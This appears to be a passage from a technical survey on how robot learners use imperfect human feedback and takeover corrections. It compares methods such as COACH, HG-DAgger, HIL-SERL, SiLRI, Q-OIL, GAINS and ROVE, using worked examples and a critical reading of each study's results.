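People don't always use a score to judge what the learner has just done. Thomaz and Breazeal watched people train a simulated kitchen robot and found that some used the reward to indicate what the robot should do next. People also tend to offer praise as encouragement. According to Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, Thomaz and Breazeal saw people change how they gave rewards as they formed an idea of how the robot worked, and suggested treating human feedback as advice.

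Advice about future actions is particularly harmful if the learner assumes that feedback is late. For example, a robot may have just put a spoon in the wrong place and be turning towards the flour when the teacher praises it, meaning "yes, the flour". A learner that shifts feedback back by a second credits the praise to the spoon placement instead. Assuming a longer delay makes this worse, although it would help if the teacher were just slow.

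Encouragement causes a different problem. If a teacher gives a struggling agent a few generous scores to keep it going, as one might with a child, the scores make it more likely to repeat whatever it was doing but don't motivate it.

### Yesterday's learner changes today's score

People also judge a performance by comparison with the last one they saw. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, and Ramesh and colleagues tested for it in six randomised experiments with 900 online workers. Each worker watched two short videos of programs playing an Atari game and rated each from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent). The second video showed a moderate player, which scored around half as much as a fully trained program. For the first video, one group saw a player that had barely begun to learn, another saw an expert, and a control group saw a moderate player. The researchers hid the game scores and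 used the control group's ratings of its first video as the baseline.

In Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout, people who had first seen the beginner rated the moderate player higher than the control group did, and people who had first seen the expert rated it lower. Rating a second video can't alone explain this, because the two groups' ratings shifted in opposite directions. The test statistics imply that a randomly chosen person from the beginner group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the control group about two times in three, counting ties as half. The expert group's ratings were lower than the control group's about as often.

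In another Pong experiment, the workers could see the game score. Seeing a beginner first still raised their ratings of the moderate player. Seeing an expert first still seemed to lower them, but that difference was no longer statistically significant ($p=0.07$). An objective standard such as the score may therefore weaken the effect without removing it. The effect disappeared in Pong when the player in the second video was 80% of the way through its training, perhaps because its quality was easier to recognise.

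To test how this could affect a learner, Ramesh and colleagues simulated teachers that scored actions lower and lower depending on past performance. In the worst case, the learner's performance in an Atari game fell by 98%, which shows how badly a learner can do if it treats scores from different times as points on one fixed scale. People's contrast effects may not do this much harm, because the experiments with people measured a single shift between two videos, while the simulated teachers applied a steady skew throughout training.

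### Better than what?

Comparing the learner with its own past could actually be useful, provided that the algorithm expects it. COACH, one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues describe as a response to inconsistent human rewards, treats a score as an estimate of the action's advantage. This is the action's value minus the average value of what the learner would currently do in that state:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

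Suppose an action is worth 0.6. Early in training, the learner's usual choice in that state is worth 0.3, so the action's advantage is 0.3 and the teacher praises it. Once the usual choice is also worth 0.6, the advantage is zero and the teacher gives no feedback. When the learner's usual choice is worth 0.7, the original action has an advantage of −0.1 and the teacher mildly criticizes it. The teacher has applied the same standard each time, but would appear inconsistent under a measure based only on the state and the action.

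Some human feedback fits the description of scores as advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour. Ramesh and colleagues cite an observation by Isbell and Shelton that the number of rewards people gave fell rapidly as their learner improved. If the learner adds up rewards, this decline looks like the teacher losing interest in the behaviour they wanted. If the scores are advantages, it means the behaviour has become normal for the learner.

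COACH uses the score $f$ to change the policy directly. With $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $\alpha$ for the step size, the basic update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

A positive score makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. This also protects the learner from a teacher who is generous to everything. If someone adds the same bonus $b$ to every score in a state, the average effect on the update is proportional to

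$$b\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The bonus makes individual updates noisier, but it doesn't push the policy in any direction. A learner that adds up rewards, by contrast, could be better off never finishing. The protection does depend on the teacher scoring every action. If they add the bonus only when they happen to be paying attention, and they pay more attention to dramatic moves, the learner will make more dramatic moves.

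However, only some comparisons are advantages. COACH can use a judgement like "better than you did yesterday", which compares the learner with itself. But a teacher who has just worked with an expert learner may compare a beginner with the expert and criticise the beginner's best moves, which teaches the beginner to avoid them. The contrast experiments are closer to this second case, since they varied which player people had seen before. They also asked people for a rating from terrible to excellent rather than a comparison.

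GUIDE isn't designed for scores of either kind. The network that takes over from the teacher uses only the state and the action as inputs. If a person praised a move in the first minute and was neutral about it in the ninth, the network learns a score in between and keeps rating the move as moderately good after the person has stopped praising it.

### When the teacher gives no feedback

When teachers give feedback by pressing buttons, their most common response is often to press nothing. What this means depends on the teacher, since some people praise good moves and ignore bad ones, while others step in only when something is wrong.

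Take a teacher who praises 70% of right moves and criticises 10% of wrong ones, and is otherwise silent. Silence follows 30% of right moves and 90% of wrong ones. If the learner thought beforehand that a move was equally likely to be right or wrong, then after a silence

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.9}=0.25$$

For a teacher with the opposite habit, who praises 10% of right moves and criticises 70% of wrong ones, the probability that a move is right after one silence is 0.75. If the learner repeats the move three times and gets three independent silences, the odds are 27 to 1 that the move is wrong with the first teacher and 27 to 1 that it is right with the second, even though neither teacher ever gives false feedback.

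Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) built a learner around this idea in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. It interprets silence according to the teacher's habits, so it can learn from steps that get no feedback. With a new teacher, a learner has to infer those habits during training. The teacher's response when the learner repeats a praised move is a better clue than the overall count of praise and criticism, because even a generous teacher finds plenty to criticise in a beginner. If the teacher usually stays silent the second time, silence probably doesn't mean disapproval.

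Many systems ignore the moments when a teacher gives no feedback, or count them against the teacher, as Huang and colleagues' accuracy measure does. GUIDE avoids this problem by requiring a score at every step, but this presumably has a drawback too. A teacher who looks away may leave the pointer where it was, and the learner then receives scores the teacher didn't mean to give.

### Ratings from 46 passers-by

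A person's background might predict some of these habits. To test this in *CHARM*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) set up a screen in the atrium of a university building and recruited 46 passers-by, who received snacks as a reward. Participants answered a questionnaire about their trust in robots, experience with robots, education, teaching experience, teaching style and personality. They then watched a simulated robot arm assemble a nut and prepare coffee. Each person saw three attempts at each task, by programs with little, medium and long training. The robot paused every 30 actions for a rating from very dissatisfied (−2) to very satisfied (+2).

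Fang and colleagues compared the ratings with a reward function they had derived from expert demonstrations. When they sorted the ratings and the rewards into negative, neutral and positive, participants agreed with the reward function 52% of the time on average, and the best participant did so 74.5% of the time. The ratings themselves had a correlation of 0.56 with the reward.

A person who agrees with the standard only half the time isn't necessarily a poor judge, because the standard measures how closely the robot's behaviour resembles what experts did, not how good it is. A robot that makes progress in an unusual way can get a low reward and still reasonably be rated as satisfying. The neutral category adds to the disagreement, because one person may call a reaction "neutral" that another would call "slightly satisfied".

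People with more robot experience agreed with the reward function somewhat more often, with a correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.16 for a relevant education. Fang and colleagues call anything above 0.1 noteworthy, but with 46 people and one accuracy score per person, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be significant at the 5% level. Teaching experience and trust in robots had weaker correlations. Fang and colleagues had thought that people who trust robots might forgive more of their errors, but they found little support for this. None of the characteristics was strongly related to response time. People responded about a second after each pause, but a robot that stops and waits doesn't test reaction time in the way a moving one does.

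The stronger result came from predicting individual ratings. Fang and colleagues trained one network on the robot's reward alone and another on the reward plus the questionnaire answers.

| What the network knows | Correct on the five-point scale | Correct on good or bad |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 20% | 50% |
| The robot's reward | 33% | 79% |
| The reward and the person's questionnaire | 56% | 87% |

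They conclude that human characteristics help predict feedback. But they split the 4,655 ratings into training and test data at random, so nearly everyone had ratings in both. Each person contributed about a hundred ratings, and their full set of questionnaire answers is probably distinctive enough to identify them. The network could have learned that the person with a particular set of answers rarely gives a 2, without learning how robot experience or personality affects feedback in general. To show that the questionnaire helps predict a new person's feedback, they would have to test the network on people whose ratings weren't in the training data.

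Knowing who gave a rating raised accuracy on the five-point scale by 23 percentage points. It wouldn't have helped much if differences between people were mostly random error, so people had rating habits that lasted at least through the session. On the good-or-bad question, it added only 8 points. Much of the difference between people therefore seems to lie in how strongly they express an opinion, and less in whether they approve.

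### Errors or a different way of teaching?

Developers can do more about some of these differences than others. A learner can correct for a teacher who marks harshly once it has enough of their marks, but it can't recover a judgement the teacher never made because they weren't watching.

Differences in how teachers use a rating scale are the easiest to correct. Suppose one teacher's scores average 7 with a typical spread of 1, and another's average 4 with a spread of 2. An 8 from the first and a 6 from the second are both one spread above that teacher's average, so a learner can treat them as the same opinion. *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar method called STEADY, which first reconstructs which of a person's scores are positive and which are negative, then rescales them using the statistics of that person's feedback.

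They also had two groups of online workers judge a robot, one with scores and the other with good-or-bad labels. People were less consistent with scores than with labels when they judged the same behaviour twice, but this difference disappeared when small mismatches counted as agreement. In a robot reaching task with non-expert teachers, learners did better with the rescaled scores than with raw scores or good-or-bad labels. The raw scores therefore contained useful information that was misinterpreted when a learner treated the scale as fixed.

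Rescaling can go wrong if the teachers have seen different behaviour. If one person's average is 7 because their learner was playing well, subtracting the average makes good play look mediocre. Rescaling is safest when everyone scores the same behaviours, but this is rarely possible in live training because each learner develops differently under its own teacher.

To deal with a teacher whose standard drifts, Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, return to GUIDE's setting and turn the scores into preference comparisons. Their method compares two pieces of behaviour only if they occurred close together in time, and it treats nearly equal scores as no preference. If a teacher has become stricter over ten minutes, the scores from minute 1 and minute 9 aren't comparable, but two scores from the same half-minute probably are.

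This version beat GUIDE when the feedback was of high quality. The condition matters, because if drift and personal scales were all that separated good teachers from bad ones, removing them should have helped the bad ones most. Some people's feedback apparently remains poor even when the learner uses only the order of scores given close together. A late reaction would survive this treatment, for example, and so would a failure to notice that the learner was searching the same corridor twice. (The settings may also have suited some people better than others. *Pref-GUIDE* uses the same window and the same no-preference range for everyone, and suggests a short warm-up with each person to adjust them.)

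A second version trains a reward model on each person's feedback and combines the models' predictions by majority vote. It performed well even when individual feedback was noisy, and it beat both GUIDE and the hand-written reward, which Zhang and colleagues had described as an upper limit for their method. Like any method that pools teachers, it works only if their mistakes differ. Voting would not remove a shared tendency to praise, though that tendency does less harm when two options are compared, because a bonus added to both cancels out.

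## How good are people's corrections, and how should a learner use them?

When people take over from a struggling robot, they choose a better action than the robot more often than not. But their corrections are worse than the actions people choose when they demonstrate the task from the start, and nearly a third of corrections leave the robot further from its goal. Learners that copy corrections tend to improve quickly but can then get worse. Checking corrections against a reward usually makes learning slower at first but less dependent on who gives the corrections.

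### Copying corrections or storing them

In takeover training, the person and the learner share the controls. If $g$ is the probability that the person is in control, given what has just happened, the robot's actual behaviour is a mixture of the person's policy $\pi_h$ and the learner's policy $\pi$:

$$\pi'(a\mid s)=g\,\pi_h(a\mid s)+(1-g)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

People therefore shape the training data both by when they step in ($g$) and by what they do next ($\pi_h$), and someone can be good at one and poor at the other.

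HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, trains a policy to copy people's corrections. HG stands for "human-gated", because the person decides when to take over. The method adds every corrected state and action to the demonstrations and retrains the policy by behaviour cloning. It uses no reward, so a hesitation or a fumbled grasp counts as much as a clean recovery. People also step in most often where the task is hard, which is often where they struggle too.

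HIL-SERL, the system that learned to press a memory card into a motherboard, stores corrections as experience for reinforcement learning. It keeps one pool of everything that happens during training and another of human actions only, and draws equally from the two for each training batch. Suppose the person has controlled 500 of the first 10,000 steps. If the learner drew evenly from all 10,000, corrections would make up 5% of its training examples. With two pools they make up about 52%, ignoring the initial demonstrations, so the learner uses each correction about ten times as often.

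A learner can use a correction often without copying it, because it eventually assigns a low value to a correction that knocks the plug over. But it can't tell good corrections from bad ones until it has seen enough successes.

### Eight people at the controls

To find out how good corrections are, Teegavarapu and colleagues asked eight people who were used to controlling robots remotely to supervise a simulated arm as it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL: lifting a cube, putting a can in a bin and putting a square nut on a rod. Each person supervised all three, and the 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, of which people controlled about 40,000. They used a 3D mouse that could move the gripper and open or close it but not rotate it, which made it easier to react in time.

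Each correction's score is the number of steps left to the goal after the action, divided by the number left after the best action. Demonstrations were scored the same way. Corrections averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for demonstrations. If the best action would leave the robot 20 steps from the goal, an action with a score of 3.16 would leave it about 63 steps away. Corrections scored worse than demonstrations for every participant.

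About 83% of whole corrections made slower progress than an expert would have, and 30.1% set the task back. For single actions, the person's choice was better than the robot's 52% of the time for the lowest-scoring participant, only slightly better than chance, and 70% of the time for the highest.

Part of the gap between corrections and demonstrations probably comes from where they begin. A demonstrator starts with the arm in a sensible position, while someone making a correction starts with a can slipping out of the gripper and has to work out what the robot was trying to do. DAgger's guarantee depends on how easily the teacher can recover from the learner's mistakes, so poor recovery matters even if the same person gives excellent demonstrations.

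The score also exaggerates errors made near the goal. An action that wastes 4 steps scores 3 if the best action leaves the robot 2 steps from the goal, but 1.1 if the best action leaves it 40 steps away. Corrections that cluster around the final grasp or insertion would therefore score worse than demonstrations even if the person wasted no more time. In addition, the score is calculated as if the reference policy takes over after each action. A person who backs the gripper away to try another angle therefore appears to be moving further from the goal, although backing away may be the sensible start of a plan.

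### A program that steps in when progress stalls

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their finding that people step in when progress stalls into a simulated supervisor. With $V^*(s)$ for the value of a state under the reference policy, the supervisor's decision depends on how much the value has changed over the last $k$ steps:

$$\Delta=V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})$$

The supervisor takes over with probability $\alpha$ when $\Delta$ is below a threshold $\delta$, and with probability $\beta$ otherwise. Fitting the rule to the human data gave $k=9$ and $\delta=-0.158$. The threshold is negative, so the value has to fall before the robot counts as stalled. If values run from 0 to 1 with $\gamma=0.99$, a robot 40 steps from the goal would have to slip back to about 67 steps away within nine steps, which looks more like dropping the can than pausing over it.

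Once the rule triggers, a partly trained policy supplies the correction for a length of time drawn from the human data. This policy succeeds 50–70% of the time, so the simulated supervisor makes mistakes in its corrections as well as in its timing.

The researchers then checked whether experiments with this program would lead to the same conclusions as experiments with people. Four people supervised six learning methods on the cube and can tasks, for 48 runs in total. The methods were HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL, two versions of Q-OIL, reinforcement learning with an added copying term, and RLIF, which penalises whatever the robot was doing just before a takeover. The progress-based program put the six methods in exactly the same order as the four people did. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, where $d_i$ is the difference between a method's two ranks and $n$ is the number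 of methods:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A perfect match gives 1. Six methods can be ranked in 720 orders, so a random order would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching. But some of the order may have been easy to predict, because Q-OIL did best and HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn in the time allowed. If any reasonable simulation would put the two Q-OIL versions at the top and the two failures at the bottom, only the order within each of the three pairs would be uncertain, and the chance of a perfect match by luck would be 1 in 8.

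The human ranking is also uncertain because it comes from four supervisors. Repeating the experiment could easily swap two neighbouring methods, and one swap would lower the correlation to 0.94. The researchers had also fitted the rule to people using the same interface on the same kinds of task, so the match is good evidence that the rule is useful in that setting but weak evidence that it would rank methods correctly for another robot.

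With other simulated supervisors, HG-DAgger did better when the supervisor stepped in after single bad actions, and HIL-SERL did better when it stepped in at random. A researcher who tested with only one of those supervisors could have recommended a method that works less well with people.

### Following people where they are consistent

A learner can use imperfect corrections by following them more closely in some states than in others. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, looked at recordings of an operator hanging a decorative knot on a hook. The operator picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements varied a lot near the hook, where the task needs precision. The researchers' method, SiLRI, keeps the learner close to the operator's actions where those are consistent, as in the pickup, and gives it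 more freedom where they vary, as near the hook.

SiLRI trains a network on the human actions to predict the person's average action $\mu_h(s)$ in each state and the spread $\sigma_h(s)$ around it. The learner then maximises its total reward $J(\pi)$ while staying within a distance of the average that depends on the spread:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\pi(s)-\mu_h(s)\rVert\le\kappa\,\sigma_h(s)\ \text{ for every } s$$

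To enforce the limit, SiLRI learns a weight $\lambda(s)$ for each state and minimises

$$\frac{-Q(s,\pi(s))+\lambda(s)\lVert\pi(s)-\mu_h(s)\rVert^2}{1+\lambda(s)}$$

The weight grows wherever the policy is outside the limit and shrinks towards zero wherever it is inside. When the robot learned to open a cabinet, the average weight quickly rose above 1 and later settled at about 0.3. In the one-dimensional example of a copying penalty, a weight of 1 leaves the learner with half the teacher's error, and a weight of 0.3 leaves it with 23%.

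The researchers trained real robot arms on eight tasks for 40 to 65 minutes each. On four of the tasks they also ran 15 trials per method in which everything stayed in place, and another 15 in which someone moved the object while the robot was working. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | HG-DAgger, object moved | HIL-SERL, object moved | SiLRI, object moved |
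|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a bin | 93 | 93 | 100 | 7 | 33 | 93 |
| Push a T-shaped block | 53 | 27 | 67 | 27 | 20 | 47 |
| Hang a knot | 53 | 0 | 100 | 27 | 0 | 53 |
| Pick up a spoon | 87 | 47 | 87 | 27 | 27 | 80 |

HG-DAgger did noticeably better than the other methods in the first ten minutes of training. On the knot task, it later fell to 40% as the operator added more poor corrections, while SiLRI reached a steady 100%. On the bin-closing task, a version of SiLRI with the weight on its copying term fixed at 0.5 also started fast and then lost ground as imperfect corrections accumulated. Removing the copying term gave about the same final result as the full method, but 13 minutes later. So copying helps most at the start, and its weight has to fall later for the learner to keep improving.

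HIL-SERL scored zero on the knot task partly because of the set-up. The objects could move by up to 30 cm and the gripper could rotate freely, while earlier experiments with such methods kept movements below 10 cm. A larger space requires more exploration before the first successes, and HIL-SERL relies on successes alone to identify which corrections were good.

### A skilled and an unskilled operator

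Zhao, Jin and colleagues also compared two operators on the T-shaped block. One knew the controls well and took 99 steps on average to complete the task, while the other was prone to mistakes and took 125. Each operator trained one learner with SiLRI and one with HG-DAgger.

In the last ten minutes of an hour's training, SiLRI succeeded about 74% of the time, averaged over the two operators. HG-DAgger averaged 63% at the end, with a lower confidence bound that fell to about 40%. If that bound is one standard deviation below the average of just two runs, it equals the score of the worse run, so HG-DAgger would have scored about 40% with one operator and 86% with the other. That is a very large difference, given that one operator was only 26% slower than the other.

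But each operator had only one run, so the difference could also come from chance variation between training runs. The operators may also have differed in when they stepped in. The comparison didn't include HIL-SERL, so we can't tell whether SiLRI's state-by-state limit protected it from the weaker operator or whether any learner with a reward would have coped.

A larger study of driving also suggests that a learner with a reward can use help from ordinary people. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop AI*, had 40 people guide a simulated car in real time as it learned to drive. They concluded that this guidance improved training without requiring particular expertise or experience. Proficiency may still have made a difference, since a novice's help can be better than none but less useful than an expert's. Driving is a favourable case for non-experts, because most people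 know what a car should do, and a steering wheel is easier to use than the controls of a robot arm.

### Agreement isn't correctness

SiLRI uses consistency as a sign of skill, but a person can be consistent and wrong. In practice, it limits the squared distance from the person's average action to $6\sigma_h+0.1$, where $\sigma_h$ is the spread of the person's actions, averaged over six directions of movement, and each action ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose an operator always pushes a plug in with an error of 0.5 in one direction. The spread is zero, so the learner can move at most $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.32$ away from the operator's action, and at least 0.18 of the error remains for as long as SiLRI enforces the limit, even if the value estimates are perfect. More corrections from this operator would only make the estimate of the spread more certain.

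Corrections split between two good options cause a different problem. When the car approaches a post, half the corrections might steer left by 0.5 and half steer right by 0.5. SiLRI describes the person's actions with a single bell curve, so it records an average of zero, which is straight at the post, and a spread of 0.5 in the steering direction. If the other five directions have no spread, the limit on the squared distance from the average is 0.6, so the learner can move up to 0.77 away. Both good options are within that range, so the limit doesn't force the car into the post.

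But driving straight is allowed too. The corrections showed that the learner should go left or right, never straight, but SiLRI treats them only as a sign that the person isn't sure. The learner has to find out about the post from its own reward. Until it does, the copying term pulls the policy towards the middle wherever it is outside the limit.

*BEE* improves on a different weakness of the single limit. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, point out that one correction can be consistent in some directions and variable in others. Their robot starts from a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A second network predicts how a person would change each proposed movement, and how much that change would vary. With $\hat a_i$ for the predicted corrected action in direction $i$ and $\sigma_i$ for its spread,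 the distance that BEE limits is

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

When people corrected a robot arm that was plugging in a phone charger, the spread of their corrections was about three times as large in the most variable joint as in the most consistent one. If the learner divides by the squared spread, a given deviation counts about nine times as much in the most consistent joint as in the most variable one.

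BEE hung a packet of snacks on a rack in 85% of trials, while the pretrained model alone never managed it. A version with one limit per state did much worse on that task but equally well at plugging in the charger. The person's movements may vary in some joints because the task doesn't require precision there, and loosening the limit is reasonable in that case too. But BEE uses a single bell curve in each direction, so a consistent mistake or two good alternatives would cause the same problems. Zhao, Yan and colleagues also note that its estimates of the spread are less reliable where corrections are sparse.

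### Asking whether the correction was better

A learner with value estimates can judge a correction by comparing it with what the learner would have done. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, do this by treating each takeover as a preference comparison in which the person chose their own action over the robot's. Their method moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one, with a strength that depends on the estimated advantage of the person's action $a_h$ over the learner's current action $a$:

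$$w(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left[Q(s,a_h)-Q(s,a)\right]}}$$

This avoids rewarding consistency for its own sake. If the learner finds a better action than the one in an old correction, the correction loses influence. But the formula is a fairly weak filter when the only reward is 1 for success, because most differences in value are then small. If the person's action leaves the robot 40 steps from the goal and the learner's leaves it 80 steps away, their values are about 0.67 and 0.45, which gives the correction a weight of 0.56. If the distances are swapped, so that the person's action is worse, the weight is still 0.44. The Q-filter of Nair and colleagues would discard that second correction. A weak filter does less damage when early value estimates are wrong, but it also lets more bad corrections through.

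Q-OIL, the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues developed from their human study, gives the learner a small bonus $b$ for corrected actions. The bonus encourages the learner to try what the person did, and the task reward can show if it doesn't work.

A bonus of this kind could easily teach a robot to get into trouble so that someone rescues it. Suppose a correction lasts 20 steps, each with a bonus of 0.025 (the value used in the main experiments), and $\gamma=0.99$. At the moment of the takeover, the bonuses are worth

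$$0.025\times\frac{1-0.99^{20}}{1-0.99}\approx0.46$$

which is almost half the reward for completing the task. In ordinary Q-learning this value would spread backwards to the mistakes that led to the takeover, much as praise for steps in the right direction kept a bicycle going in circles.

Q-OIL prevents this by learning two sets of action values. The task critic, $Q_{\text{task}}$, learns from the task reward alone. The optimistic critic, $Q_{\text{opt}}$, includes the bonus for the current action but takes the value of everything afterwards from the task critic:

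$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+b\,\mathbf{1}[\text{correction}]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\right]$$

The learner chooses actions using the optimistic critic. The bonus can't make the earlier mistakes look valuable because it never enters the task critic. It raises the estimated value of each corrected action by at most 0.025, however long the correction lasts. For a robot 40 steps from the goal, that could make the learner prefer a person's action that is about four steps slower than the best one, but not one that is 20 steps slower.

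With the progress-based supervisor, performance was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. When the researchers used a single critic, performance fell as the bonus grew. On a small grid, the single-critic learner got stuck because the bonus had raised the value of every place it had visited.

Teegavarapu and colleagues expect the influence of the bonus to fade because people correct a good learner less often, so corrections become a smaller share of the stored experience. The fading can be slow. If 2,000 of the first 10,000 steps were corrections and the person never steps in again, corrections still make up 10% of the stored experience after 20,000 steps. Q-OIL also usually includes a copying term with a small fixed weight, which doesn't fade in the same way.

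### Tests with weaker correctors

To test how much Q-OIL depends on the corrector's skill, the researchers replaced the person with policies at four levels of training. Acting alone, the weakest correctors completed the three tasks 42%, 44% and 58% of the time, and the strongest always succeeded. With the strongest correctors, most methods reached high success rates, and HG-DAgger was competitive. All the methods did worse as the correctors got worse, but Q-OIL's performance dropped least, and its lead was largest with the weakest correctors.

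Even the weakest of these correctors succeeded at the tasks about half the time, so their advice was still roughly right. None had a consistent misconception of the kind that would mislead SiLRI. They were also partly trained programs, whose mistakes may be easier for another program to correct than a person's.

Q-OIL kept its advantage in tests on real robots. Across three tasks on a single arm, its success rates were 10–50% higher than the alternatives' with nearly 30% less human effort, though one person supervised all the training. The researchers also used it to improve a pretrained model on two tasks that need two arms. The robot trained with Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, while the one trained by reinforcement learning with a copying term never did. Training took 17 takeovers with Q-OIL and 36 with the alternative. On the other task, pouring coffee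 beans from a test tube, the success rate was 70% with Q-OIL and 30% with the alternative, but each was tested only ten times.

### When people step in at different times

All of these methods use what people do after taking over. The timing of a takeover is also useful, since it suggests that something has just gone wrong. RLIF learns from this timing by penalising the step before each takeover, which works only if people step in at about the right moment.

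*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing two operators 100 videos of robots failing at 52 tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would have taken over. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings of the same video. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. If a robot takes ten actions a second, a shift of 3.3 seconds moves the penalty by 33 actions.

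The test may not exactly reflect live supervision, because an operator knows by the fifth viewing when the failure is coming, and stepping in late has no consequences. But it isolates variation within one person, since the robot behaves identically each time.

GAINS, the researchers' method, gives 10 points for success and takes away 1 point for the step before a takeover. The same action in the same state can therefore lead to quite different totals, depending on whether the person steps in and what follows. An ordinary critic learns only the average total, while GAINS learns the distribution of totals by estimating a set of its quantiles (the levels that the total falls below with a given probability).

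During training, GAINS samples several candidate actions and picks the one whose lower range looks best. In the main experiments this range covers the lowest 70% of the distribution. Suppose one action always leads to a total of 6, and another leads to 10 half the time and 2 the other half. Both average 6. For the second action, the average of the lowest 70% is

$$\frac{0.5\times2+0.2\times10}{0.7}\approx4.3$$

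so GAINS picks the steady action. It therefore avoids actions that sometimes end in a takeover, even if it can't tell exactly which step prompted the person to act.

In simulation, people chose when to step in and trained programs supplied the corrections, which separates the effects of erratic timing from those of clumsy movement. On a task of pushing boxes to their targets, GAINS reached 94% success, much better than RLIF and HIL-SERL. On two easier tasks, a method that mainly copies actions with high estimated values did about as well, presumably because the programs' corrections were reliable. When people supplied the corrections on two real robots, GAINS reached over 90% success within an hour at inserting a USB connector and picking up a spoon.

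It is less clear how much of this comes from handling erratic timing. On the box task, removing the cautious choice of actions lowered the success rate by 13.4%. Restoring a standard setting for how strongly the critic responds to large errors lowered it by 30.7%, but that setting affects how fast any rare success reward spreads. A direct test would compare people with steady and erratic timing. Caution also has a drawback if the supervisor is nervous. Someone who grabs the controls whenever the gripper comes near a glass teaches the learner to avoid the glass, even if the task is to pick it up.

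Another approach is to have a rule, rather than a person, decide when the teacher intervenes. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes TS2C, in which the teacher is a trained policy that takes over based on estimated value. If the learner passes a post on the left when the teacher would have gone right, a rule that compares actions would interrupt it, but a rule based on value lets it continue because both routes are equally good. The learner can therefore learn from a mediocre teacher without having to imitate it. However, the rule needs a reasonable estimate of value, which a human teacher doesn't provide.

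### Corrections on a humanoid robot

Corrections are hardest to give when the robot is hard to control. *ROVE* (2026) describes a humanoid with two dexterous hands and 50 dimensions of movement. When the robot is about to fail, a supervisor pauses it. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment then tries to match the robot's pose before taking over. Even highly skilled operators hesitated at first, pulled the hands back, or took time to get used to the position they started from.

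The researchers call this stage adaptation and separate it from the recovery that follows. Their reward subtracts 1 point for every step and 500 for a failure. When a person takes over, they apply the 500-point penalty at the end of the adaptation stage. Suppose the operator fumbles for 60 steps and then finishes the task in another 100. The total is about −100 from the start of the recovery but about −660 from the takeover, so the fumbling counts as part of the failure. If the penalty were applied at takeover instead, the fumbling would look like the start of a successful recovery.

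ROVE also gives more weight to good outcomes when it estimates the value of a state. If attempts from one state end with a total of −100 half the time and −600 the other half, the ordinary average is −350. ROVE minimises a squared error that weights outcomes above the estimate by $\tau$ and outcomes below it by $1-\tau$. With $\tau=0.9$, the estimate $v$ satisfies

$$0.9\,(-100-v)=0.1\,(v+600)$$

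which gives $v=-150$. This is sensible if the bad outcomes reflect clumsy operators, since the better attempts show what is possible from there. If the good outcomes were luck, the estimate is too high. Finally, ROVE labels the 30% of movements with the highest estimated advantage as good and the rest as bad, trains the policy on both with their labels, and steers it towards the good kind when the robot acts.

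The researchers tested this on erasing a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster. A policy trained with HG-DAgger on the same kind of takeover data did worse on both tasks than one trained only on demonstrations, and it often moved hesitantly. With ROVE, three rounds of new attempts and corrections raised the success rate from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 57% to 87% on the toaster. The corrections contained useful information, but copying all of them also taught the robot the operators' hesitation.

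The evidence for placing the penalty after the adaptation stage is weaker. With other settings equal, moving it to the moment of takeover reduced success on the whiteboard from 65% to 50%, a difference of three erased marks over 20 trials.

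## Can a learner tell which teachers to trust?

A learner can work out how reliable its teachers are if it has something to check them against, such as its own results, a few questions with known answers, or several people's judgements of the same situation. Without such a check, a poor teacher and a good one who disagrees with the majority can produce the same data. Early methods assumed that the learner already knew its teacher's reliability, $C$.

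### What two approvals are worth

In *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013), a teacher says "right" or "wrong" after the learner's actions. The paper's algorithm, Advise, treats each answer as a judgment of whether the action was the best one in that state. It does not add the answer to the reward, so the learner gains nothing by repeating a loop of actions to collect praise.

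Suppose an action is equally likely to be right or wrong before any feedback, and each answer is correct with probability $C$, independently of the others. If the action is right, the chance of getting $h^+$ approvals and $h^-$ disapprovals is proportional to $C^{h^+}(1-C)^{h^-}$. If it is wrong, $C$ and $1-C$ swap places. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{right})=\frac{C^{h^+}(1-C)^{h^-}}{C^{h^+}(1-C)^{h^-}+(1-C)^{h^+}C^{h^-}}=\frac{C^{D}}{C^{D}+(1-C)^{D}}$$

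where $D=h^+-h^-$ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals.

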